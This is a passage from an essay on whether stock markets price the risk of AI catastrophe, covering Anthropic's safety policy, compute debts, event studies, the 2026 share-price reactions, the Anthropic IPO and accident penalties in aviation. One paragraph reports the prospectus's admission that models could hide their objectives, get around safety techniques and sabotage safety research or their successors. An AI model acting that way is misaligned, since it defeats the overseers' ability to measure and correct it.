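- It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't establish that it was high.
- American politics had turned against regulation, and the federal government had done little about AI safety.
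- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable government hackers was not yet possible.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

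Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. It will delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. The first promise closely resembles the leader's behavior in the race model, where precautions grow with the size of the lead. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July.

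The argument about rivals is reasonable for a single company, but every other developer can make it too, and if they all do, nobody pauses. It also depends on the careful company's judgment of how bad its rivals are, and a company with a great deal to gain from continuing may not judge them fairly.

It is unclear whether investors influenced the decision. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in the same month. The timing is weak evidence, because AI companies are nearly always raising money, and Anthropic didn't mention investors in its stated reasons. But a company that expected to fall behind during a pause would presumably also expect more difficulty raising its next $30 billion.

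Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to race other AI companies, and its directors can sacrifice profit for safety. Outsiders can't force them to do so, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how the directors strike that balance.

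Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as building self-improving AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Bills that arrive even if a company slows down

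AI developers have made slowing down more expensive by committing to buy large amounts of computing in advance. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not anyone uses its models. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

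Most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its own commitments.

Fixed bills like these make profit fall much further when sales drop slightly. A hypothetical developer with $70 billion of yearly revenue, $50 billion of computing costs and $10 billion of other costs makes a profit of $10 billion. If a delayed model reduces its revenue by a tenth and it can cut its computing costs by a tenth too, its profit falls to $8 billion. If it still has to pay the full computing bill, its profit falls to $3 billion.

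Anthropic is in a better position than this may suggest. Mowshowitz says it had $131 billion before the share offering, which raised another $79 billion, so it could probably survive a slow year. It also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on serving customers. If it paused a training run, it could use some of that computing capacity to sell more of its existing models, provided customers wanted them. The commitments are mainly a problem if sales fall, so a pause is costly to the extent that it reduces sales.

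The large cloud companies have made big bets on AI demand too. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that their bonds, other debts, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans could require them to pay slightly more than $4 trillion in total.

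The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in an AI developer that uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. The report addressed financial stability and did not argue that debt makes developers careless about safety. But these arrangements give many more companies a reason to want AI sales to keep growing. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceX's AI business are together due at least $390 billion from Anthropic, even though some of them compete with it.

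### When fear of AI raises the price of AI shares

AI companies would find it harder to raise money if investors who fear AI avoided their shares, but some of these investors might buy them instead. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that people who think AI could take their jobs can buy AI shares as insurance, since the shares should do well if AI drives down their wages.

In Chen's model, a typical household faces a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity that leaves it worse off. Total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share of it halves, so its own consumption falls by 25 percent. The winners are people who own private AI businesses, such as founders and early investors. The household can't invest in these businesses because it can buy only publicly traded shares.

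AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends before the singularity and 32 percent afterwards. The economy also grows, so each dollar of AI dividends becomes $3.20 and each dollar from other companies becomes $1.20. Under Chen's assumptions, an extra dollar matters about 3.2 times as much to the household after its consumption falls by 25 percent, so it would value the $3.20 as much as it values roughly $10 today.

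The next table gives the resulting price-dividend ratios, meaning the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend.

| Annual chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, and a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 1 percent annual chance, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. An AI company that paid out $10 billion a year would be worth $265 billion, compared with $133 billion for another company with the same payout. The AI company could therefore raise money more cheaply because people feared what it was building, whereas market discipline would make raising money more expensive.

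The risk of extinction weakens this effect. AI shares are useful as insurance only if the household survives the singularity, so their price falls by 23 percent if a fifth of singularities are fatal, while other shares lose about 10 percent. Extinction risk affected both companies equally in the earlier supermarket example, but here it lowers the price of AI shares more because extinction happens in the futures where they would otherwise have paid the most. Even so, AI shares remain 70 percent more expensive than others relative to their dividends.

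AI agents wrote the body of the paper from Chen's outline and checked their drafts against Chen's tests. Chen wrote the preface and corrected a few errors by hand. Chen says in the preface that Proposition 3, which is about when a household would block AI development, is incorrect as written because the outline should have left extinction risk out of that part of the model. The results in the table don't depend on that proposition.

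A bigger limitation is that nobody has measured how much of the price of AI shares comes from this kind of insurance. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but ordinary growth in profits could explain much of the difference. The premium should also shrink as households become able to buy more of the AI industry. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have helped, but households still can't buy shares in AI companies that don't exist yet.

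### Customers, spending and shared limits

Customers may reward caution even if competition between AI companies doesn't encourage it. Businesses supply about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and pay by usage, so an accident that frightened them could reduce sales within days, much faster than a lawsuit could penalize the company. Since investors value the company at roughly 40 times its yearly sales, permanently losing a tenth of those sales might cost shareholders $150 billion. In the race example, skipping precautions would stop being profitable if it cost the company about a quarter of its sales on average.

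But business customers pay mainly for reliability in their own work. A bank wants a model that doesn't corrupt its accounts, and has much less reason to care whether the same model would help someone else design a pathogen. Customers can also punish caution. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

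Investors don't always reward the company that races hardest. Meta's shares fell by more than 10 percent in a day in April 2024, and again in October 2025, after it told investors to expect heavier spending, much of it on AI. If investors refused to pay for bigger data centers, the race might slow down without anyone intending to make it safer. But Meta raised its capital spending from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, and other shareholders couldn't stop it because Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. Investors were also objecting to the effect on profits, which a company could address by cutting safety research as easily as by buying fewer chips.

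A limit on every developer is more promising because it removes the reward for getting ahead. In the race example, if a rule made both companies take precautions, their chances of winning would be the same as if both skipped them, and each company would be worth $30 billion more. Shareholders might therefore support the rule even though they would oppose the same precautions at their own company alone. The rule would also have to cover foreign rivals, or they would gain the 10-point advantage.

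Even a universal limit could cost shareholders money by postponing profits. If investors require a 10 percent annual return, delaying all of a $1.5 trillion company's future profits by three months would lower its value by about $35 billion, slightly more than the $30 billion its owners would save. The actual loss might be smaller, because the company would keep earning money from existing models during the delay.

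Cloud suppliers' debts make a shared slowdown harder in one respect than a pause by a single company. If one developer cuts back, its supplier can offer the spare computing to a competitor, but if they all do, the supplier may find no other buyer and will still have to make payments on its loans and leases. This may partly explain why AI shares fell after industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026.

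## How have markets reacted so far to warnings about AI catastrophe?

AI shares fell on Monday, September 14, 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spent the weekend calling for slower development. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, described it as the day the debate about existential risk reached the stock market. But shares move every day for many reasons, so the fall alone doesn't show what investors were worried about.

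### How an event study works

An event study measures a share's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return that the market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

R is the share's return on the day of the news, and M is the overall market's return. The share's average return when the market doesn't move is a, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. Researchers estimate both a and b from the share's earlier returns, usually over several months. If a is zero, b is 1.5 and the market falls by 2 percent, the share should fall by 3 percent. If it falls by 4 percent instead, its abnormal return is −1 percent.

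That 1 percent could still be due to chance, because rumors, large orders and ordinary business news move shares every day. Averaging over many similar events helps, since unrelated movements partly cancel out. If a share's abnormal return on an ordinary day is typically of size σ, and a warning changes the price by d, distinguishing the average effect from chance takes about (2σ/d)² warnings.

The table applies this to a company whose investors require a return of 10 percent a year and expect no payments for five years, as in the earlier valuation of Anthropic. Each warning raises investors' estimate of the annual chance of a disaster that destroys the company.

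| Increase in annual chance of disaster | Fall in share price | Warnings needed if σ is 2% | Warnings needed if σ is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.6% | 7 | 58 |
| 0.2 points | 3.1% | 2 | 15 |
| 0.5 points | 7.6% | 1 | 3 |

A σ of 2 percent is plausible for a large established company, and 6 percent for a volatile new one. An extra tenth of a percentage point of risk would cost the owners of a $1.5 trillion company about $24 billion, but detecting that effect in a volatile share could take 58 such warnings. So one or two famous cases can reveal only very large changes in investors' opinions.

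The famous cases are also a biased sample. Journalists look for an explanation after shares fall, so a warning is more likely to make the financial news if it comes before a bad day on the stock market than before a quiet one.

Another limitation of event studies is that they would mostly miss fear of human extinction from AI. They subtract the market's return, which removes the effect of any fear that lowers all share prices equally, and fear of extinction would do roughly that, as the example of the AI company and the supermarket showed. Event studies can still pick up fear of an accident that would cost one company money or bankrupt it.

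### Ten years of news about AI risk

Famous cases are scarce, but researchers can also study thousands of ordinary news stories. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asked whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk earn higher returns, which would mean that investors demand a risk premium for holding them. Shen began with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Such articles rose from 0.31 percent of the total in 2016 to 7.7 percent in 2025.

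The study had four stages:

- Software sorted the articles into 18 recurring topics. Shen read 20 leading articles on each and dropped four topics that were rarely about harm from AI.
- Shen compared the vocabulary of the other 14 topics with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that divides AI risks into seven types. Only four types matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.
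- For each of the four, Shen measured how much news appeared each day and subtracted the amount that the previous day's news would predict. The remainder is the surprise.
- Each month, Shen estimated how strongly every US share had moved with these surprises over the previous three months. The fifth of shares with the highest sensitivity then competed against the fifth with the lowest over the following month.

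Only misinformation passed the test reliably. After allowing for well-known influences on returns, such as company size and recent performance, the most sensitive shares beat the least sensitive by 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month, or 6 to 7 percent a year. A second method, which compared more than 3,600 companies each month, gave a positive and statistically significant result for misinformation in all 30 versions Shen tried. None of the 90 corresponding estimates for the other three types was significant. The misinformation result also held when Shen used only data from before ChatGPT's release.

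The 30 out of 30 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those versions share most of their data. Before the adjustments, the gap between the two groups of shares was 0.43 percent a month, which could easily be chance. Shen also tried 75 versions of the adjusted comparison, and only 24 were significant, even by a lenient standard.

The bigger difficulty is that the name of Shen's misinformation measure is misleading. The measure comes from a single topic about elections, politics, online platforms and AI regulation, and its peaks were mostly policy news. They included the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order, voluntary safety commitments by technology companies, and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 agreement between governments on AI safety. Shen therefore treats a surge in this news as good for business, because it tends to mean clearer rules. Shares that do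 well on such days presumably do badly when policy is uncertain, and investors want a higher return for holding them. On this reading, Shen found a premium for uncertainty about AI policy, which is a cost to companies, but none for the harm that the policies are meant to prevent. Shen notes that research on climate news has also found a premium for policy risk.

Shen's study did not test the risk that matters most here. The MIT catalog has a category for AI system safety, which ranges from unreliable performance to severe failures of whole systems, but no topic matched it closely enough to produce a measure. The sample did include articles about this kind of danger, such as one on a famous AI researcher's fear of human extinction, but they were too scattered or too mixed with other subjects to form their own topic. The study therefore provides no evidence that investors ignore the danger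 of catastrophic AI failures.

Two features of the method would have made such a premium hard to find anyway. Like an event study, it can't detect a danger that lowers all share prices equally. It also misses any reaction within the first few hours, because Shen matched each day's news with share prices on the next trading day to avoid using information that investors didn't yet have.

### September 2026, day by day

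The best-known warning of 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced on Tuesday, September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic and warned that the AI race could end in human extinction, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and a colleague then put the odds of extinction from AI above 10 percent. By Thursday, the warnings were familiar enough on Wall Street that Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a satirical list of risk factors for an AI company's share offering, one of which was that the company could not guarantee its products would not bring about the collapse of civilization.

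Investors had three full trading days to respond to Coxon's resignation before the weekend. According to Roytburg, worries in San Francisco reached New York only on the following Monday, which suggests that the resignation itself had little effect on prices. This is a journalist's impression, not a measured abnormal return. High US inflation figures also came out on Friday, so even a fall that week could have had another cause.

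On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing independent monitoring of AI models during development, regulation of the whole industry, and international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that AI stocks fell sharply on Monday in Asia and Europe, and then in the United States. Its figures for SoftBank and SK Hynix are from the close of trading, and the others are from earlier in the day.

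| Company | Role in AI | Change on September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large investor in OpenAI | −10% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −6% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −5% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | −1.6% |
| Meta | Develops AI models | +1.4% |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI software | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | Develops AI models, cloud computing | +2% |

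The Nasdaq Composite was down 1 percent at one point, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), it closed only 0.56 percent lower, and the S&P 500 lost 0.48 percent.

The pattern fits fear of slower growth much better than fear of a disaster. Alphabet and Meta build frontier models, so an accident could expose them to lawsuits, while a memory chip maker would be a less obvious target. If investors had become more afraid of accidents, they should have sold the developers' shares at least as heavily as the chipmakers'. Instead, the communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, finished 3.3 percentage points ahead of the S&P 500, and the technology sector finished 1.2 points behind it.

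Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that spending explained the split. If AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centers and collect the profits from the ones they already had. Nvidia would lose sales because those companies are its customers. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and others could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. Both explanations are about which companies would gain or lose business, and they could be right even if nobody on Wall Street had changed their mind about extinction.

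SoftBank's 10 percent fall seems to be the closest available measure of how investors judged a single developer, since OpenAI has no share price. But the fall may also reflect a delay in SoftBank's chance to sell its OpenAI stake at a profit, because Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would not list until 2027, according to Xinhua.

Other news also moved prices that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel because of fighting in the Middle East, the ten-year US Treasury yield reached 5 percent, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday. *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices* (Venema, 2026) lists energy costs and bond yields alongside the selling of AI shares. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) attributes part of the afternoon recovery to cheaper oil. President Trump also rejected the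 idea of AI regulation that day, which may have persuaded some investors that no slowdown was coming.

The Nasdaq fell by 0.84 percent on Tuesday, one and a half times Monday's drop, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the fall to an expected rise in interest rates. A drop the size of Monday's was evidently not unusual that week. The gap between chipmakers and their customers was the unusual part of Monday, September 14.

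### Warnings that are also good news

A warning about AI can raise a developer's share price even if investors believe it. Coxon told readers not to underestimate the technology's power, and a more powerful technology is usually worth more to the company that sells it. Suppose a warning persuades investors that the annual chance of losing the whole company is 0.2 percentage points higher and that future profits will be 5 percent larger. Under the assumptions in the first table, the extra risk alone would lower the share price by 3.1 percent, but with the extra profit the price rises by nearly 2 percent. An observer who saw only the price would wrongly conclude that investors had ignored the warning.

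The two effects are hardest to separate when the warning comes from a developer, because developers know more than outsiders about both the danger and the product. The most striking example is Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In its prospectus, made public on October 26, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan reports several more specific admissions. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into its successors. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives,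 so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they are safe. The company also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

About 69,800 of the prospectus's 240,000 words cover risks of every kind. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that each harm appears only as a possible cost to Anthropic. For example, the prospectus never mentions that people may lose skills by relying on AI, because that loss wouldn't obviously affect the company. This omission is to be expected given the legal meaning of "material". Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would account for the harms to everyone else.

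An event study of the prospectus is impossible because Anthropic had no share price in October. The best available test is whether people still bought the shares. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) reported sales of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in total, with the banks using their full option to buy extra shares. The offering went ahead in the same week as a November 18 statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the first day of trading.

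Strong demand doesn't prove that buyers dismissed the danger, because they could have accepted the estimate of Amodei, the chief executive, and still thought the shares were cheap. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Spread over ten years, the lower figure is about 1 percent a year. If that annual risk continued indefinitely, it would take roughly 15 percent off the share price under the assumptions in the first table. The first trade on November 19 was 34 percent above the offer price, so the full discount would have been less than half of that gap.

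### The share price since the listing

The price has swung far too widely since then to reveal a discount of that size.

| Date | Anthropic share price | News around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | Center for AI Safety statement |
| November 19, open | $111.50 | First trade |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | Nasdaq down 2.3% |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | Fall in technology shares |
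| November 27, close | $91.88 | Nasdaq up 2.3% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | Training delay, rumors about revenue and encryption |
| December 3, high | $123.18 | Encryption news, coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 index |

Whether Anthropic's first day of trading looks like enthusiasm or disappointment depends on the starting price. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price but 13 percent below the opening price. Most of the decline took about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anyone attributing the decline to the safety statement or the protesters would have to explain why they had no effect until after the first trade.

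Anthropic's share price hit a low of $73.85, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), then rose by two thirds in less than two weeks. Opinions about human extinction can't have changed enough to explain the rise.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026)) and closed up 15.86 percent, while the Nasdaq gained 1.45 percent (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)). If the share normally moves one for one with the index, the abnormal return was 14.4 percent.

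The 7 percent gain is surprising because competition is supposed to punish a safety delay. Any reasonable penalty would have been small, however. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, postponing all of a company's profits by six weeks lowers its value by only 1.1 percent, and this delay affected a single future model. The gain is also hard to explain by safety alone, because investors would have had to believe that the delay permanently removed an annual risk of almost half a percentage point. Anthropic had promised only six weeks of extra work and a further review in January.

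There were other explanations for the rise. Seventeen minutes after the market opened, 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) attributed it to rumors that November's revenue had beaten expectations. The chip analyst Jeff Pu was predicting that annualized revenue would grow about 10 percent in a single month, from $81 billion. Anthropic was also rumored to have used AI to find new ways of defeating encryption, which would be alarming for internet security and a sign of a very capable model.

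Anthropic's share price had risen nearly 11 percent on the previous trading day, before the announcement, which was an abnormal return of 8.7 percent by the same rough measure, using the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The company had traded for only six days before the delay, so nobody could estimate b properly or say what an ordinary day looked like. We can reasonably conclude only that a short delay for safety didn't obviously hurt the share price, which makes it harder for other companies to claim that investors would never tolerate one.

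### When the danger reaches somebody's own assets

A few days later, on December 3, news about encryption moved several stock prices. Investors were weighing both a push by technology companies to adopt stronger encryption and a statement by US agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)). Zscaler, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Fortinet, which sell protection against cyberattacks, gained between 11 and 14 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks dominate December 3 session gainers, led by Zscaler's 14.2% surge* (2026).

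Bitcoin lost 13.65 percent of its value in 24 hours. There were headlines that day about whether AI could help somebody break the cryptography that stops thieves from spending other people's coins, in which case Bitcoin's owners would lose money directly. But coins untouched for 17 years had also suddenly started moving, which may have frightened owners for a separate reason. Meanwhile, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trading at a record price.

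One day of trading can't settle much, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) points to another source of support for Anthropic's shares, its coming entry into the Nasdaq 100, which would make index funds buy them. But the pattern is what one would expect if investors price the dangers of AI only when they fall on an asset's owners. People who held something that AI might break sold it, people who expected demand for protection bought shares in companies that provide it, and the developer at the center of the rumors didn't suffer.

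An older case shows how quickly a developer's shares can fall when a mistake threatens its own business. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its chatbot Bard made a factual error about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent in one day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion, while the Nasdaq fell 1.7 percent. The error hurt nobody, but investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just presented a rival product.

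Actual accidents would be a better test, but they are difficult to study in the same way. OpenAI, the developer being sued over attacks by its AI agents, has no share price. A bill of a few hundred million dollars would be too small to notice in the share price of Alphabet or Microsoft. Many incidents also have no clear date, because the harm builds up for months before a journalist or a court reveals it. A convincing study would choose its incidents before looking at prices, leave out days with earnings reports, and compare the results with randomly chosen dates, as Andrews and Farboodi did for bond yields around model releases.

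### Three explanations for the weak reaction

Investors may think the risk of catastrophe is small. They could be right, and this explanation doesn't require any flaw in the market. It also fits the calm after Coxon's resignation, since investors who have already heard and rejected the argument that AI could cause extinction have no reason to sell when another researcher repeats it.

Alternatively, investors may take the danger seriously but have no profitable way to act on it. This is most plausible for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on a bet, and for disasters so rare that a fund betting on one would lose its clients before it happened.

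Or investors may expect other people to bear most of the cost. This explanation is most plausible for a survivable disaster whose damages exceed what the company could pay, or for misuse that courts blame on the customer.

All three predict a weak response to a warning, so collecting more warnings won't distinguish between them. Other evidence could.

| Evidence | Investors think the risk is small | Investors can't profit from acting | Investors expect others to pay |
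|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential survey of fund managers | Low estimates of the risk | High estimates | High estimates |
| Price of a contract that pays within a year if a large but survivable AI disaster happens | Cheap | Expensive | Expensive |
| Surprise court ruling that makes developers liable for harm they had escaped paying for | Little reaction | Little reaction | AI shares fall |

The survey and the contract would show whether investors believe in the danger, but only the ruling would show whether their indifference depends on who pays. The ruling would provide a test similar to the one Akey and Appel used for polluting companies.

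How much the share price moves depends on which ruling researchers study. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion disaster, liability for half of the harm would already bankrupt the company, so raising it further would not move the share price. A ruling that raised liability from zero to half of the harm would expose the owners to losing their whole investment. If they thought such a disaster had a 1 percent chance each year, the share price should fall by about 14 percent, which researchers could detect from a single event at all but the most volatile companies.

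For harm that falls on strangers, the existing evidence slightly favors the third explanation. Investors moved a lot of money within hours when AI news threatened chip sales, Google's search business or the safety of bitcoin, so they are clearly paying attention to AI. They haven't visibly reacted to danger to people outside the market, but they also wouldn't react if they thought that danger was negligible. Nothing in AI has yet tested the liability explanation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't test it either, because investors have known about it since 2024 and any effect should already be in share prices.

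## Have falling share prices made companies safer after accidents?

No AI accident has yet been large enough to show whether shareholders make developers safer, but airlines, chemical makers, oil companies and utilities have had disasters. Their share prices usually fell afterwards, but the falls disciplined companies only if managers there or at rivals then took more care.

Economists divide up the fall to see where it came from:

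reputational loss = fall in market value − legal costs − other direct costs

Legal costs include fines, compensation and cleanup, and other direct costs include losses such as a destroyed factory. The rest of the fall in a company's value is an estimate of the business it will lose because customers, suppliers and lenders trust it less. Suppose an explosion takes $500 million off a company's value, and investors expect $300 million in legal costs and $150 million in repairs. The reputational loss is then $50 million. Courts and regulators decide the legal costs, so the reputational loss is the only part of the penalty that the market itself adds.

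### Plane crashes

Reputation ought to matter a great deal to airlines, because the people they put in danger are their own customers. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) compared 34 crashes between 1964 and 1987 that involved pilot error with 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6 percent on the first day and 2.3 percent over two days, a loss of roughly $31 million in 1990 dollars. They fell about half as much when the airline was not at fault. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only the airlines that are to blame, but the estimate for the no-fault crashes is so imprecise that the true effect could have been the same in both groups.

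Legal bills made up little of the loss, since airlines carry insurance for both the aircraft and the passengers' claims. Higher premiums over the next five years cost the average airline about $10 million, which explains a third to a half of the loss. Lost customers might explain the rest. A 1988 study by Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that crashes had virtually no effect on bookings while the government regulated fares and routes. After deregulation in 1978, an airline that had a crash lost a total of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over the next four months. That estimate rests on only 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

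Passengers may care about safety even if the reaction to a crash is small. If they already expect an airline to have one fatal crash every ten years, a crash after ten years gives them no reason to change their minds. The threat of losing customers could be keeping airlines safe, because an airline that crashed every year might lose all its customers.

There is also some evidence that financial pressure makes airlines more dangerous. Nancy Rose studied 35 American carriers over three decades and found that when an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, its fatal accident rate the following year was more than 15 percent lower. The link was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines. Something else could have caused both the low profits and the accidents, but if poorer airlines spend less on maintenance and training, a penalty that drains a company's cash could make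 another accident more likely.

Major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though the number of flights grew at least tenfold, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter from the US commission that investigated BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, so aircraft makers had a strong commercial reason to improve safety. Regulators helped too. After the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in the late 1970s, their passenger fatality rate fell by more than half.

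### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing's shares fell by almost 7 percent that day. The company's early statements drew attention to the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions, and on March 1, 2019 the shares closed at a record high. Nine days later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the shares lost 11 percent, or about $27 billion, in two trading days. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

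Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, and by January 2020 the company expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion, much of it from compensating airlines and slowing production. The criminal settlement a year later came to $2.5 billion, of which only $244 million was a fine. Most of the cost therefore came from customers who couldn't fly the planes they had bought.

An earlier case suggests that investors care more about a grounding than about a crash. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10 percent of its market value in the four days after one of its DC-10s crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people. It lost another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the model. When a DC-10 crashed in Iowa ten years later, the FAA did not ground the fleet and the shares kept pace with the market. About a third of passengers avoided the plane for two weeks, but most had stopped avoiding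 it within eight weeks.

Losing tens of billions of dollars was evidently not enough to make Boeing build its planes carefully. It fixed the 737 MAX's software, and the FAA let the plane carry American passengers again after 20 months. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA then capped the MAX's production rate.

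Commercial pressure had also helped create the original problem. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing's managers therefore had a strong reason to play down the new software to satisfy customers, who later lost trust in them.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Most people who live downwind of a refinery never bought anything from its owner, so they can't take their business elsewhere as airline passengers can. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested whether the stock market punishes companies for harming people like these. According to *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?*, a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to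 2000, measured share returns over two days around the first press report, and compared the losses with the fines in the 148 cases where they knew the amount of the fine.

The companies lost value, but only about as much as their legal penalties, and those with larger penalties lost more. Karpoff and colleagues found no sign of a meaningful additional loss from damaged reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the work in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. They found smaller falls in value in more recent cases, again with no significant reputational loss.

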